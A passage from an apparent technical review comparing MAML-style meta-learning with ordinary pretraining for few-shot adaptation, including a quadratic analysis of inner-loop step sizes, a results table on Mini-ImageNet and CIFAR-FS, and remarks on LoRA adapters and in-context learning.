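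The quadratic case suggests how this can happen. One inner step of size η multiplies the loss along a direction of curvature a by (1 − ηa)². For a = 10 and η = 0.05 the factor is 0.25, so the outer loop need not optimise the starting point along that direction, because adaptation removes most of the loss there. For η = −0.05 the factor is 2.25, so the outer loop has to find a starting point that is accurate in the directions that matter most to the tasks. A new task's few noisy examples may not be enough on their own to correct errors in those directions reliably.

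This is consistent with the bounds for biased regularisation, which concern adaptation to a new task from a given starting point. But it undermines the assumption that the same inner loop should be used to learn the starting point and to adapt from it afterwards. The tuning results of Hendryx and colleagues also cast doubt on that assumption.

### Few-shot adaptation with pretrained models

To be worth the extra effort, meta-learning also has to outperform ordinary pretraining followed by fitting a small classifier. Goldblum and colleagues compared the two approaches in 2020, using ResNet-12 on five-class tasks from Mini-ImageNet and from CIFAR-FS, a few-shot version of CIFAR100. In the table, "clustered features" means ordinary training with an added penalty on the ratio of within-class to between-class variance.

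| Training | Mini-ImageNet, 1 example | Mini-ImageNet, 5 examples | CIFAR-FS, 1 example | CIFAR-FS, 5 examples | Hours on Mini-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 56.2% | 76.7% | 69.5% | 85.7% | 7.0 |
| Ordinary, clustered features | 59.4% | 78.2% | 72.3% | 86.3% | 7.4 |
| MetaOptNet | 62.6% | 78.6% | 72.0% | 84.2% | 88.0 |

Meta-learning has a clear lead only in the first column. With five examples on CIFAR-FS, even plain pretraining beats it, and on Mini-ImageNet pretraining takes less than a tenth of the training time. The penalty on features closes much of the remaining gap without controlling any distance between weights. MAML's features were slightly less clustered than those from ordinary training, however, so clustering does not explain every meta-learning method. Goldblum and colleagues and Hendryx and colleagues cite earlier findings that, with large enough networks,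 ordinary pretraining equals or comes close to many specialised few-shot methods.

Pretrained models have since become far larger, and they are now usually adapted by training a small adapter such as LoRA. The 2026 guarantees of Zhu and colleagues, for instance, concern adapters on a general-purpose language model that had not been meta-trained for the tasks. A large language model can also learn a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. The distance moved is then zero, so a bound based on that distance cannot distinguish a prompt that works from one that does not.

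Meta-learning is still used where there are many small, related tasks. The 2025 work on Wikipedia sockpuppets uses Reptile, and the 2026 work on personalisation learns a prior for LoRA adapters from earlier users, combining a pretrained model with a learned starting point. For general few-shot image classification, the case for MAML-style training rather than using a strong pretrained network was already weak in 2020. Current practice suggests that it has weakened further, although practice also reflects convenience and cost. A fair test would use the same large pretrained model and the same tasks for both approaches, and vary only how the starting point for adaptation was learned.
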